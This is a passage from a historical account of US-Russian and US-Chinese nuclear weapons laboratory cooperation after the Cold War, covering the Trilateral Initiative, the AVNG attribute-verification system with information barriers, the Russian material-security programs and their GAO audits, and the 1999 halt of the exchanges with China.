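| At most 35 inspectors at once for the cable measurement in a standard test, and 45 in an unusual one | The site from a large foreign presence |
| Access to the test location only along agreed routes, and no entry to areas the host's staff have left before the explosion | Unrelated work nearby, and equipment with nobody guarding it |
| Host staff take the photographs that inspectors request | Anything secret in the background |
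| Both sides seal the recording stations when the inspectors are away before the test | The recorders from tampering by the host, and the host from unseen changes |

These rules applied to tests from late June 1991, 200 days after the treaty came into force, but by then the Soviet Union had stopped testing. In the protocol, two rival governments agreed on protections as specific as the length of cable a host may cut off, but no American team found out how those protections would hold up in a dispute at Semipalatinsk.

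### Plutonium in a closed container

In a nuclear test, the most revealing signal arrives before the useful measurement begins, so a switch can separate them. Timing can't separate the signals from a warhead in a container, because the gamma rays and neutrons that show it contains plutonium also give clues to how much plutonium there is, its shape and the materials around it.

Early arms treaties avoided the problem by limiting missiles and launchers. Inspectors could check compliance with the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty using tape measures and plumb bobs, according to Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies' *Technology R&D for Arms Control* (2001), an issue of a US Energy Department magazine. In the 1990s the United States and Russia also wanted to check plutonium from dismantled warheads. Russian specialists visited Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant in Colorado, in July 1994,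 and Americans visited the Siberian plant at Seversk a month later. On each visit the two sides demonstrated instruments that inspectors might use.

Weapon experts from both countries also met in Moscow for three week-long sessions to decide which properties would identify plutonium from a weapon. They chose the presence of weapons-grade plutonium, a mass above a certain threshold and the shape of the object. Some of this information was secret, but the experts ignored the problem because an agreement to exchange classified information seemed close. The planned inspections then failed because of classification. Bukharin explains in *Russian and US technology development* that technical solutions became more important in the late 1990s, as it became clear that the two countries would not exchange classified technical information.

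By then they had brought in a third party, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world to check that countries do not divert it to weapons. On September 17, 1996, US energy secretary Hazel O'Leary, Russian minister of atomic energy Viktor Mikhailov and IAEA head Hans Blix launched the Trilateral Initiative in Vienna to let IAEA inspectors verify material from American and Russian weapons (Nicholas, 2023, *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative*). Mikhailov had led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada in 1988.

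This made secrecy more important, because most IAEA member states have no nuclear weapons and a leak could help one of them build its first bomb.

### Attributes or templates

An attribute check tests whether an object has a few properties that any object of its kind must have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A template check compares the object's radiation with a recording from an object that inspectors accept as genuine, much like matching a fingerprint.

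Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies reported that most negotiations seemed to be moving toward attributes, because nobody had to keep secret measurements after an inspection. A template is a secret recording that somebody has to store between visits. The host cannot let the inspector keep it, and the inspector cannot be sure the host will leave it unchanged. This problem matters much less when one government owns both the objects and the templates. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which handles American weapon components, has used templates since 1996 to confirm its inventory and incoming parts. Russian specialists proposed new ways of using templates in inspections.

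An attribute check is easier to fool than a template. Any lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the threshold passes, so a host could submit spare plutonium and keep the warhead. A template would probably catch that substitution, but only if the first object was a real warhead. Inspectors cannot open a weapon to check, because that would reveal its design, so the Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* concludes that any verification scheme has to accept some uncertainty. The weakness of attribute checks mattered less to the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to verify plutonium leaving the weapons programs, whether or not it came from a warhead.

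Nicholas, Johnson and colleagues (1998), a team from four American laboratories, recommended that the Initiative use instruments based on unclassified attributes. The attributes the three parties settled on were the presence of plutonium, the ratio of one plutonium isotope to another, and a minimum mass.

### From container to light

The engineers called their system AVNG, an abbreviation that refers in part to its two instruments, a neutron counter and a gamma-ray detector. American, Russian and IAEA specialists described it in a joint paper (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, 2001).

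The operator first calibrates the gamma-ray detector, measures background radiation and tests the neutron counter with a piece of californium, a metal that gives off neutrons. The container then goes into a shielded enclosure between the detectors to be measured. The operator has no keyboard, only simple switches for choosing among these four types of measurement.

The gamma-ray detector checks whether the plutonium is weapons-grade. Each isotope, or variety of atom, gives off gamma rays at its own energies, so the relative strength of the signals shows the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 by mass. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240, so the ratio must be below 0.1 to pass the test.

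The neutron counter provides the other measurement needed to calculate the mass. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons in small bursts, and the pattern of bursts shows how much plutonium-240 is present. Suppose the counter measures 60 grams of it and the gamma-ray detector measures a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06. Dividing 60 by 0.06 gives 1,000 grams of plutonium-239, for a total of about 1,060 grams, ignoring small amounts of other isotopes. The three parties had not agreed on a mass threshold by 2001, but if it were 500 grams, this object would pass on both ratio and mass.

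A computer inside the barrier makes this calculation and compares the results with the thresholds. The 60 grams, the 0.06 and the 1,060 grams could all be secret, so they stay inside. The computer sends out only a yes or no for each attribute, through a one-way data barrier. A panel can show the inspector each answer as a green or red light.

The design made it hard for any other information to get out. Metal shielding blocked radio signals. The computers had no hard drives and stored measurements only in memory that was erased when the power went off. A separate circuit, called the security watchdog, would cut the power if anyone broke in during a secret measurement.

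Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secret information if the inspector is free to choose the questions. An inspector who knows that a weapon contains between 0.5 and 8.5 kilograms of plutonium could ask whether the mass is above 4.5 kilograms, which would halve the range, and then halve it again with the next question. Ten answers would narrow the mass to a range of about eight grams. The thresholds therefore have to be fixed before the inspection. Leaving a keyboard off the measuring device, so that inspectors can't change them, protects the secret as much as the metal shielding does.

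### The demonstration at Los Alamos

American engineers showed a first prototype at a Trilateral Initiative workshop at Los Alamos in June 1999. They combined several technical solutions in one machine, from standard IAEA software on a desktop computer to a small custom-built computer, so that the specialists could debate them. The detailed requirements for AVNG came out of that workshop.

The main demonstration took place at Los Alamos on August 16, 2000. It was not part of the Trilateral Initiative, although many of the same American and Russian specialists took part. A delegation of Russian officials watched the machine measure a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*. The machine checked six attributes.

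| Attribute | Test |
|---|---|
| Presence of plutonium | Several characteristic gamma-ray signals stand out clearly from the background |
| Weapons-grade | Less than 0.1 gram of plutonium-240 per gram of plutonium-239 |
| Mass | At least 500 grams of plutonium |
| Age | Older or newer than January 1, 1997 |
| Absence of oxide | The neutron and gamma-ray signs of plutonium oxide do not both appear |
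| Symmetry | Neutron readings in each of eight groups of detectors are within 15 percent of the average |

The mass threshold revealed no secrets, because the United States had already declassified the fact that all its plutonium pits contain at least 500 grams. The oxide test distinguishes plutonium metal, the form used in pits, from the powder that plutonium forms with oxygen.

After the delegation arrived, the Americans started and calibrated the machine. They first ran it on two unclassified objects in open mode, which lets an inspector see the raw data. One was an uneven stack of plutonium plates with too much plutonium-240 for weapons. The other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. Both should have failed some of the tests, so the Russians could see whether the machine could report a failure.

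The Americans then switched the machine to secure mode and measured the pit. The machine showed that the pit had the declared characteristics of weapons-grade plutonium without releasing classified information. Next the Russians chose one of the two earlier objects, the oxide, and the machine measured it again in secure mode to check that it gave the same answers as before. The Americans also showed that the machine shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier. At the end, with the power off, the Russians could examine the equipment up close and question the engineers.

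This was a demanding trial for the Americans because they had to put a real weapon part into a machine in front of foreign specialists. The Russians had less evidence to judge by, since Americans had built the machine and supplied the pit. The second oxide measurement was good evidence that secure mode did not turn every light green, but a machine with a hidden circuit that detected the pit's container would have passed the same demonstration.

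### Two kinds of trust in one machine

The host must be assured that the inspection equipment leaks no secrets (certification), and the inspector must be assured that the same equipment gives accurate results (authentication). Steps that help one often harm the other.

The host has to worry about a hidden transmitter or memory if the inspector brings the machine, and the inspector has to worry that the lights are rigged if the host builds it. Inspecting the machine before use helps each side only until the other has been alone with it. Once the machine has measured a real weapon, the host has a strong reason never to let it leave the building, so the inspector cannot take it home to examine it.

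Ordinary instruments avoid this difficulty because inspectors test them on samples they have checked themselves. Langner and colleagues explain that this fails for weapons because the best samples would come from the stock the inspector is supposed to verify, and checking one independently would reveal classified information. The inspector has to use unclassified plutonium instead, which may be quite unlike a weapon part.

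The American, Russian and IAEA engineers tried several remedies. They wrote the requirements together, so that every side had discussed the machine's purpose and parts. They also kept the software to a minimum, put it on chips that nobody could rewrite and left out unnecessary functions, because a machine with fewer parts has fewer places to hide something. Old electronics also help, since a chip designed decades before an inspection is unlikely to contain a trick meant for that inspection.

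Another remedy was to separate the security functions from the measuring functions. AVNG has an open mode and a secure mode, in which the inspector can see only the lights. Someone trying to cheat would want the machine to behave differently in secure mode, but its detectors and computers receive no signal indicating which mode is on. An inspector who has watched it measure known objects in open mode therefore has some reason to expect the same behavior in secure mode.

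American engineers were also developing a tool that imitates a detector's electrical pulses. An inspector could feed these pulses into the machine and see whether the right lights came on, without relying on plutonium from the host.

The 1990 protocol offered another remedy, a random choice between identical units. This would also suit a barrier, if the inspector could take apart one copy while the host used another on the weapon. But random choice is more convincing for a cable than for a computer, because a cable contains little, while an examiner who takes a computer apart can still miss an altered chip or a few altered lines of software.

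The prototypes also sometimes failed in secure mode but worked in open mode. The engineers spent a great deal of time looking for the cause because they had no diagnostic information in secure mode. Langner and colleagues suggested letting only the host see error codes. The inspector would then have to trust that the host could only read the codes and not send anything back, so they proposed another one-way barrier for that display.

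### Why no treaty used an information barrier

By 2001 the technology was advanced enough for MacArthur et al. (2001) to write a contractor's specification, based on the American demonstrations, for an attribute system with an information barrier. It included test plans, a training plan and a list of spare parts. In September 2001 the leaders of the Trilateral Initiative reaffirmed plans for contracts to build an AVNG prototype in Russia, aiming to develop an instrument for the Russian Fissile Material Storage Facility. But the Initiative ended in 2002 (Shea and Rockwood, *Nuclear Disarmament*).

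Inspectors never used a barrier routinely under a treaty, partly because the engineering was unfinished. In late 2001, the mass threshold was still undecided, and it was unclear how inspectors could stay confident in the machine across a very large stock of plutonium.

The lack of a binding commitment probably mattered more. The Trilateral Initiative had no concrete goal for how much material each country would submit. It offered a technical and legal framework for countries that wanted to reduce their stocks. A government with no duty to submit plutonium had little reason to accept the cost and risk of a new machine in its storage sites. The treaties that did bind Washington and Moscow to cut their arsenals relied on counts of missiles and launchers, which inspectors could check from the outside.

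The Initiative produced a model agreement for IAEA verification, and Shea and Rockwood argue that it could still be the basis for agreements between the agency and states with nuclear weapons.

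## What did American and Russian weapons laboratories do together after 1991?

The laboratories ran physics experiments, improved security around plutonium and enriched uranium, exchanged ideas on warhead safety and tried to find civilian work for weapon scientists. Much of this happened through a laboratory-to-laboratory program, in which the laboratories dealt with each other directly with their governments' approval. The program began among people who had measured nuclear tests together in 1988.

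### Missing paychecks and uncounted plutonium

Russia inherited about 600 metric tons of weapons-usable plutonium and highly enriched uranium, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003). As little as 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium is enough for a bomb, so the stock could have supplied at least 24,000 bombs. One or two people could carry enough for a bomb, and the material isn't radioactive enough to be very dangerous to handle.

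Soviet security had relied on closed cities, close surveillance of workers and severe punishment. These measures worked well against outsiders, but they depended on a police state that was falling apart. In *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table of American participants published in Los Alamos Science, the Los Alamos physicist John Shaner recalled a chief designer at Sarov explaining that the United States had built controls into its system because it had always had open borders. Russia, the designer said, had relied on sealed borders and a disciplined military, and it no longer had either.

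Russian plants kept many paper records, but nobody used them to draw up an inventory. Managers had to make a set number of weapons from a set amount of material. If a process went well, they set aside the leftover plutonium in case they ran short, and after a while they lost track of it. When American specialists visited the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow in 1994, they found a reactor with a large amount of highly enriched uranium and a guard who had no rifle.

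By January 1992, scientists at Sarov who knew how to build nuclear bombs had missed paychecks while prices soared. Steve Younger, who ran the Los Alamos side of the first joint projects, compared their situation to being unable to buy insulin for a diabetic child. President George H. W. Bush worried that Iran or Iraq might hire some of the scientists.

### From the Nevada mess hall to Sarov

Some of the scientists had known of each other for decades. Max Fowler at Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii at Sarov both used explosives to squeeze magnetic fields to very high strengths. Fowler first came across Pavlovskii's work in 1965 but did not meet him until 1982. In the meantime, Los Alamos began copying one of Pavlovskii's generators at the request of the US Air Force. The project cost almost $300,000, and Pavlovskii later asked why the Americans hadn't ordered one from him.

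The Joint Verification Experiment (JVE) and the treaty talks in Geneva turned these occasional contacts into months of daily work. In the mess hall at the Nevada Test Site, Vadim Simonenko of the Snezhinsk laboratory tried to persuade Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, that the two countries should go on to do joint scientific experiments. In August 1990 Shaner and three colleagues from Livermore visited Snezhinsk by invitation, and their hosts proposed 13 topics for joint work. That October Mikhailov negotiated in Moscow with an American team over the switches that would keep inspectors' cables from recording secrets. He surprised the Americans by inviting them to Sarov, which no American had visited before.

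Washington was slower. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, demanded a plan for future contacts, and Shaner wrote one in December 1990. The laboratory directors would visit each other first, then the two sides would choose topics and procedures, discuss the technical details and begin work. The council was preoccupied with the Gulf War, and Los Alamos heard nothing for about nine months.

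Fear of a brain drain changed this. On December 16, 1991, Energy Secretary James Watkins asked his laboratory directors how to keep Soviet weapon scientists at home. Hecker suggested asking the directors of the Russian laboratories, and Watkins told him to do so. The Russian directors came to Livermore and Los Alamos in early February 1992. Hecker and five colleagues landed at Sarov on February 23 (Hecker 2017, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

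Hecker calls the friendships of 1988 the most momentous result of the effort to ratify the treaty. They probably explain why the visits took only two months to arrange once Watkins agreed, and why the Russians preferred Los Alamos to other partners. But Los Alamos already had these friends in 1990, when its plan got no answer. Paul White, another Los Alamos participant, seems about right in saying at the round table that the personal relationships made cooperation possible once politics changed in December 1991.

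### Physics first

During the February visit, the two sides met in Snezhinsk and drafted a list of subjects for joint work, including basic science, the control of nuclear materials and the safety of warheads. The Americans signed it only after adding that it would not bind them without their government's approval. Hecker later heard that National Security Council staff had thrown their copy in the wastebasket. Watkins approved basic science and told the laboratories to take everything else through the normal interagency review.

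Los Alamos signed the first contracts in October 1992. It paid $100,000 to test a large generator at Sarov that used explosives to produce a very strong electric current, and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's magnetic-field generators, which the two teams would set off at Los Alamos. The laboratory used its own research fund because the Energy Department did not want money from its nuclear weapons budget going to Russia.

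Pavlovskii died in February 1993, before either experiment. The Sarov test took place that September, with American instruments attached to a Russian generator ten feet tall. In October eight Russians came to Los Alamos, where the teams measured how strong a magnetic field a high-temperature superconductor can withstand before it stops superconducting. In January 1994 the laboratories signed a master contract worth up to $2 million, which let them start a new project with a task order as short as two pages. They carried out six more series of experiments in 1994 and 1995.

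These were small sums even for physics, and the contracts mattered more as a test of whether the other side kept its promises. In June 1992 the Sarov director, Vladimir Belugin, had told Younger's team that Americans talked and never delivered, and that this would be their last visit unless something came of it. Hecker said that bringing the first payments made Younger "golden" in Russian eyes.

### Guards, seals and inventories

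Material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) is the set of measures that keep nuclear material from being stolen. Protection includes guards, locks, fences, metal doors and cameras. Control includes seals on containers and badges that admit only authorized people. Accounting means measuring the material and keeping an inventory, so managers can tell if any is missing. Russian sites were strongest in protection against outsiders and weakest in accounting.

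The two governments had been discussing this since 1992 under the Nunn-Lugar program. Congress had redirected $400 million of Defense Department money to the program to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The talks stalled because the Defense Department wanted to spend the money on American goods and Russian officials would not admit that they had a problem. Joe Pilat of Los Alamos blamed Washington less than his colleagues did and thought the Russian bureaucracy was at least as responsible for the stalemate.

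In the spring of 1994 Hecker proposed that the laboratories do the work themselves. Charles Curtis, the Energy Department official in charge of national security programs, had just faced criticism in Congress over reported thefts, and he found $2 million for it. Younger called Radi Ilkaev at Sarov, and the Russians agreed after a weekend of calls. By June the laboratories had signed six contracts, and by January 1995 they had a demonstration system running at Sarov, using half Russian and half American equipment.

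Participants attribute the speed of the work to the trust they had built through physics. It also went quickly because American and Sarov specialists had been discussing control systems for a planned warehouse since 1992 and already had most of a design. Despite the trust between them, plutonium security was hard to discuss. On the June 1994 trip, Hecker asked Belugin how he knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin said it couldn't happen because the consequences for a thief would be grave. He conceded "It's a problem" only when Hecker pressed him, more than two years after Hecker had first raised the subject.

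The program then grew quickly. By 1996, eight institutes of Russia's atomic energy ministry had joined. Funding that year was $45 million: $5 million for the laboratory program, $10 million for work with the Russian nuclear regulator and $30 million for civilian institutes. The Energy Department took over the government program from the Defense Department and promised to run it as the laboratories had run theirs, with contracts that paid Russians and bought Russian equipment. GAO counted $835 million committed to securing nuclear material from 1995 to 2002, and another $159 million from 1999 for Russian Navy warhead sites.

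### Warhead safety

Warhead safety had also been on the Snezhinsk list, but it was too close to weapon design for the laboratories to pursue without a formal agreement between their governments. The governments signed one in 1994, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, and limited it to unclassified technical information. *Lab-to-Lab*, a collection of participants' accounts that Hecker edited, includes chapters on a workshop about dismantling warheads safely and on TOBOS, a security system for warhead containers. The laboratories at Snezhinsk and Livermore took part, as did VNIIA, another Russian weapons institute.

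Joint work on dismantling warheads was the most politically fragile. In 1996 Pilat expected the security upgrades to survive a more authoritarian Russian government, but he was much less sure that major joint dismantlement projects would. He said a significant minority in Russia regarded all arms control and cooperation with the United States since the 1980s as treason.

### Civilian work for weapon scientists

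Three programs tried to keep weapon scientists from selling their skills. The United States, the European Union and Japan funded the International Science and Technology Center, which paid these scientists to do peaceful research. Belugin and his colleagues at first thought it almost worthless, and told Hecker they would rather share information on sensitive subjects with their old American rivals than with a broad international group. They later joined, and in 1996 Shaner estimated that the Sarov and Snezhinsk laboratories had received a quarter to a third of the center's funding of about $84 million. By 2001 Congress had provided $227 million for this center and a similar one in Ukraine, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001).

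The second program began in 1994 and was later named Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. It paired Russian institutes with American laboratories and companies to develop commercial products, and its founders hoped industry would take over the funding within five years. The third, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, started in late 1998 to create jobs in the ten closed cities of the weapons complex. GAO (2001) reported that after two years it employed about 370 people, many of them weapon scientists working part-time.

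The American participants disagreed about what such programs could achieve. Pilat noted that many Americans saw no benefit to the United States in keeping Russia's weapons laboratories healthy. Shaner replied that as long as Russia had nuclear weapons, it would be foolish to lose the people who knew how to look after them. Hecker doubted that the programs had moved weapon scientists into other work, and he did not think this was a realistic goal.

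### How the two sides limited exposure

The cooperation posed a counterintelligence risk to both countries, each of which had spent years trying to learn what the other's weapon designers knew. Fowler told Los Alamos Science that he and Pavlovskii were always trying to get information out of each other, and that this may have been part of why he enjoyed their talks.

The first safeguard was the choice of subject. At a meeting in Moscow in May 1992, Pavlovskii handed Younger a list of proposed topics and asked for comments by morning. Younger crossed out large sections because they were classified or very sensitive. Most of the remaining topics involved pulsed power, the technology of very short and strong electrical pulses, on which both countries had published for decades. That month the laboratories also agreed with the Energy and State Departments to brief Washington on everything they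 did.

The contracts set a second limit. Each named a product, such as a test or a set of generators, and Los Alamos paid only on delivery. Shaner and Younger chose this arrangement mainly because critics in Washington suspected the money would end up in weapons work or with the Communist Party. It also let both sides know in advance what the visitors would be there to do.

In August 1993 the Sarov hosts took a group of Americans into one of the most secure areas of the site to see the generator they were about to test. Large Russian technicians escorted the Americans in a ring and bumped into anyone who strayed even twenty feet from the machine. When one American stood on a chair for a better view, a smiling Russian picked him up by the knees with one arm so that he could see more.

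None of this would have protected a building full of warhead parts, where the contents were secret. The partners therefore tried to improve security there without letting Americans in. The Sarov demonstration let Russian officials see a modern control system at work, which they could then install elsewhere themselves. Russian institutes also prepared to make their own equipment for the most sensitive locations. At Snezhinsk, American specialists used photographs and video to assess the weaknesses of part of one building. The Energy Department also offered to pay for new central storehouses so it would not have to work in many separate buildings.

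Russia probably exposed more than the United States did in the early years, because it had kept its laboratories secret while the Americans already published much of their science. Hugh Casey, who ran the Los Alamos side of the commercial program, said these were the only foreign exchanges he knew of in which technical information flowed mostly into the United States. He had an interest in saying so, because members of Congress were calling the programs foreign aid.

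GAO (1999) told Congress that an Energy Department program with Russia to prevent proliferation may also have given Russian scientists defense-related information with both civilian and military uses. GAO thought this could harm national security.

### The buildings Americans could not enter

The Energy Department divided its security work into rapid upgrades, such as bricked-up windows and stronger locks, and comprehensive upgrades, such as motion detectors and computerized accounting. GAO's 2003 audit shows the progress made at different kinds of site.

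| Sites | What the program aimed to cover | Progress by January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian institutes and naval fuel stores | 110 buildings | 85 finished |
| Nuclear weapons complex | 133 buildings | 14 finished, and 98 closed to Americans |
| Russian Navy warhead sites | 36 sites | 33 with rapid upgrades, 8 of them also with comprehensive ones |
| Warhead stores of the Defense Ministry's 12th Main Directorate | Fencing for 52 locations | 42 of 123 kilometers of fence installed by spring 2002, and no comprehensive upgrades |

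Most of Russia's nuclear material was in the weapons complex, where Russia restricted American access, so only 38 percent of it, about 228 metric tons, had protection after ten years. Russian officials cited national security and secrecy laws, and some told GAO that they would probably never let Americans into the most sensitive areas.

A September 2001 agreement was supposed to open more buildings, but it covered only procedures, such as who could visit and for how long. In July 2002, Russia's atomic energy ministry used it to keep GAO auditors out of two sites because their names were not on the list. When Russia did allow access, the work could move fast. At Mayak, a large plutonium plant in the Urals, the secured stock rose from 15 to 28 metric tons in about two years.

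Secrecy does not fully explain which sites Russia opened to Americans. Warheads are at least as sensitive as stored plutonium, yet the Russian Navy opened most of its warhead sites, while the Defense Ministry's warhead directorate kept Americans out of its own. The Navy was probably more open partly because it had asked for help, in 1998, and had already worked with the Energy Department to secure its reactor fuel.

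The Americans imposed their own limits on the Navy work in January 2003. Their guidelines barred further help at most sites where crews handled warheads for deployment, because better security there might make Russia's nuclear forces more effective. The Energy Department had already upgraded many of these sites.

### Paying for work that nobody could check

The audits also examine how Washington could know what it had bought. Payment on delivery worked well for an explosion at Sarov, where the Americans were present with their instruments, but it works badly for an alarm system in a building the buyer may not enter. The Energy Department wanted access to confirm what material was inside, design a suitable system, see that it was installed properly, and check later that the staff were using it. A photograph may help with the first three tasks, but it is little evidence that the staff are using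 the system.

The US Department of Energy spent about $1 million on security upgrades for a building at Snezhinsk that department staff had never entered. An official told GAO that the department would not have approved the work under the stricter policy it adopted later.

The Defense Department had a similar difficulty with its fences. Russia's Defense Ministry agreed to install them at its own expense, but it reported only the total number of kilometers, not the locations. It also lacked the money to hire experienced contractors, at about $1 million per kilometer. The Americans refused to pay for installation at sites they couldn't see, so in spring 2002, more than four years after deliveries began, most of the fence was still not installed.

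As new buildings became harder to reach, the share of the Energy Department's material security spending that went to securing buildings fell from an average of 72 percent in 1993–2000 to 43 percent in 2001–2002. The rest paid for work such as transport security, regulations and the upkeep of installed equipment. GAO considered this work useful but pointed out that it did not bring the department closer to its goal of securing every building.

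The department defended its record by citing the number of contracts. GAO answered that many were small and some had nothing to do with securing buildings. In 2007 the department reported that it had secured 175 buildings, but GAO's audit that year, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, warned that some of them still needed planned upgrades.

The programs for scientists had worse trouble, because it is harder to verify that someone has changed careers than that a lock has been installed. GAO's 1999 audit of the two Energy Department programs found that one had spent 63 percent of its funds in the United States, according to a short summary, Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Some of the scientists had also kept helping weapons programs in Russia and other countries. The summary doesn't include a number, so it's hard to judge how serious this was. According to Government Executive's *GAO lashes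 U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008), about 15 percent of the scientists in a later sample of cases were born in 1970 or after. They were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed, too young to have worked on its weapons.

Congress had paid for this work to reduce the danger from people who had built Soviet weapons, and money spent on anyone else did little toward that goal. Still, American laboratories had real costs in managing projects, and Russian institutes needed young staff to survive.

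### Did the cooperation prevent a disaster?

In *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a 2016 book by American and Russian participants, Hecker writes that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came to pass. By his account, there were no serious accidents, no weapons were stolen or sold, very little nuclear material was lost, and only limited weapons knowledge leaked. He adds that the two sides managed these dangers without compromising each other's national security information. Hecker knows the subject as well as anyone, but he directed Los Alamos, helped start the program and edited the book, so he is judging his own work.

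The claim about weapons is the strongest, because a missing warhead would be hard to hide for 25 years. "Minimal loss" of material is much harder to establish. The *Annual Report to Congress*, a US intelligence report, stated that thieves had taken weapons-grade and weapons-usable material from some Russian institutes. Its analysts also believed that some smuggling had gone undetected, though they did not know how much. Russian plants had not kept proper inventories in the early 1990s, when the danger was greatest, so even their managers could not have known what was missing.

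It is also hard to credit the programs with preventing disasters. In January 2003, after ten years of work, 62 percent of the material still lacked American-funded protection, and no catastrophe had come from that part either. The initial fears may have been too high. At a 1996 round table, Pilat said that people had exaggerated both the theft scenarios and the brain drain. Hecker himself said that the danger of losing scientists to Iraq or Iran had always seemed quite small to him, because they were patriots who had grown up in closed towns.

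A defender of the programs could argue that they reached many of the weakest sites first. A Moscow institute with one unarmed guard, which was among the early sites to get new safeguards, was an easier target than a vault behind the double fence around Sarov. This is plausible, and it would explain how securing a minority of the material could have removed a much larger share of the risk. But the Energy Department put much of the material it could not reach in its highest threat category, so it did not consider the closed cities safe.

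The physical results are easier to confirm. At Novosibirsk the department replaced nine dilapidated buildings with one modern storehouse, and by 2003 American teams had finished work on 99 of the 243 buildings on the department's list. Hecker's verdict in 1996 was more modest than the one he gave twenty years later. He said it would be far too early to judge the effort if not for the security work, which he thought had made a real contribution. He also said he would sleep better knowing the Russians had more control over their material than two years before.

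## Why did American and Chinese weapons laboratories stop working together in 1999?

Chinese agencies halted the work in February 1999. A month earlier, the White House had released some conclusions of a House of Representatives committee, led by Christopher Cox, that accused China of stealing American warhead designs. American officials then discouraged contact as well, and later attempts to restart the exchange program failed. The committee had good evidence that China had obtained some secrets by espionage, but much weaker evidence that they came from the weapons laboratories. It published no evidence that they had passed through the exchange program.

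### Yang Fujia and the road to Lop Nur

The personal contacts began about 16 years before the program. In July 1978 a delegation of 12 Chinese scientists toured American laboratories. At Los Alamos, Yang Fujia, a physicist from Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a talk on using a proton beam to analyze the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. He already knew Ray Nix, a Los Alamos theorist, because they had both done research at the same institute in Copenhagen in 1964. Few people, even in China, knew that Yang was also close to the founders of China's nuclear weapons program.

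*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and led its effort to work with China, so he is again judging his own project.

Harold Agnew, who led Los Alamos two directors before Hecker, made the first connection with Chinese weapon scientists. At a Washington banquet in January 1979, he told a Chinese physicist that he was interested in defense science, not knowing he was speaking to Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. Yang then invited Agnew to China, and he lectured at Fudan in 1980, by which time he had left Los Alamos to run General Atomics. He agreed to return only if he could see the Lop Nur nuclear test site. Yang arranged this in 1982, and Hecker believes no Westerner had been there before.

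Agnew walked through the tunnels, watched the drilling and asked for rock samples, which he took home for Los Alamos to analyze. His hosts asked him many questions about American weapons, and he said he told them very little. They also asked for help with Permissive Action Links, devices designed to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, which the United States had described to the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Agnew passed on the request, but the US Department of Energy refused it, citing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. He thought the refusal was very shortsighted.

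In June 1988 Yang brought five Chinese weapon scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, whom the Chinese call the father of their hydrogen bomb. The next year Yang invited John Hopkins, the head of the Los Alamos weapons program, to Lop Nur. The Chinese government's suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests delayed the trip until June 1990. Hopkins traveled with his wife, Adele, who was a chemist, and three men whose work involved intelligence on foreign weapons: H. T. Hawkins and Danny Stillman of Los Alamos, and Robert Daniel of the Energy Department's intelligence office. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that only the Hopkinses were full-fledged weapon scientists. They still showed all five visitors the test site and several weapons institutes.

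Hecker mentions no agreement for Lop Nur like the one that governed the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment (JVE), and access was not mutual. A Chinese delegation visiting the American laboratories in February 1994 asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the 1990 visit, but the Energy Department refused.

### How Washington narrowed the program

After the Soviet Union broke up, Hecker worried that nuclear material in China might be as poorly guarded as in Russia. On his first trip, in March 1994, he found lax or nonexistent safety and security practices at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research center near Beijing. The main problems in China were isolation and a lack of expertise, and he did not find the turmoil he had seen in Russia.

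He sent a proposal for cooperation to Charles Curtis, the Energy Department official who had found the first money for joint work on Russian security. The proposal also covered weapon safety. The Americans had concluded from their contacts that the Chinese prevented accidents mainly through careful handling. Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the chemical explosive goes off at any single point.

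In July 1994 Robert Einhorn of the State Department wrote to the Energy Department, asking it to establish contacts between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, dates the program from this letter. Hecker objects that the letter only authorized something scientists had been preparing for more than a decade. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons and is headquartered in Mianyang, Sichuan province. The academy accepted the proposal in 1995.

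Yang had advised Hecker to come as a scientist if he wanted to work directly with the academy. An official would have to go through the military commission in Beijing, and Yang said there could be "no mixing" of the two. Hecker and four colleagues visited Mianyang in October 1994. Their hosts talked frankly about how they planned to look after their weapons once testing stopped. That week, the academy conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur, which the Americans learned about only later.

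The hosts proposed joint work in eight areas, including lasers, shock waves and computational physics. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, as the laboratories had done in Russia, and to add work on weapon safety. The State Department limited the first stage to nonproliferation and safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The State, Energy and Defense Departments, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency all oversaw the program. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese help to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea.

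Hecker writes that American laboratories lost their close ties with Chinese weapon designers because they could not follow up on the physics. Prindle describes this limited scope as deliberate. She writes that the Chinese program was meant to lay foundations for cooperation, while the Russian program reacted to an emergency. Each country paid its own costs, and the program employed two people at each of the three American laboratories.

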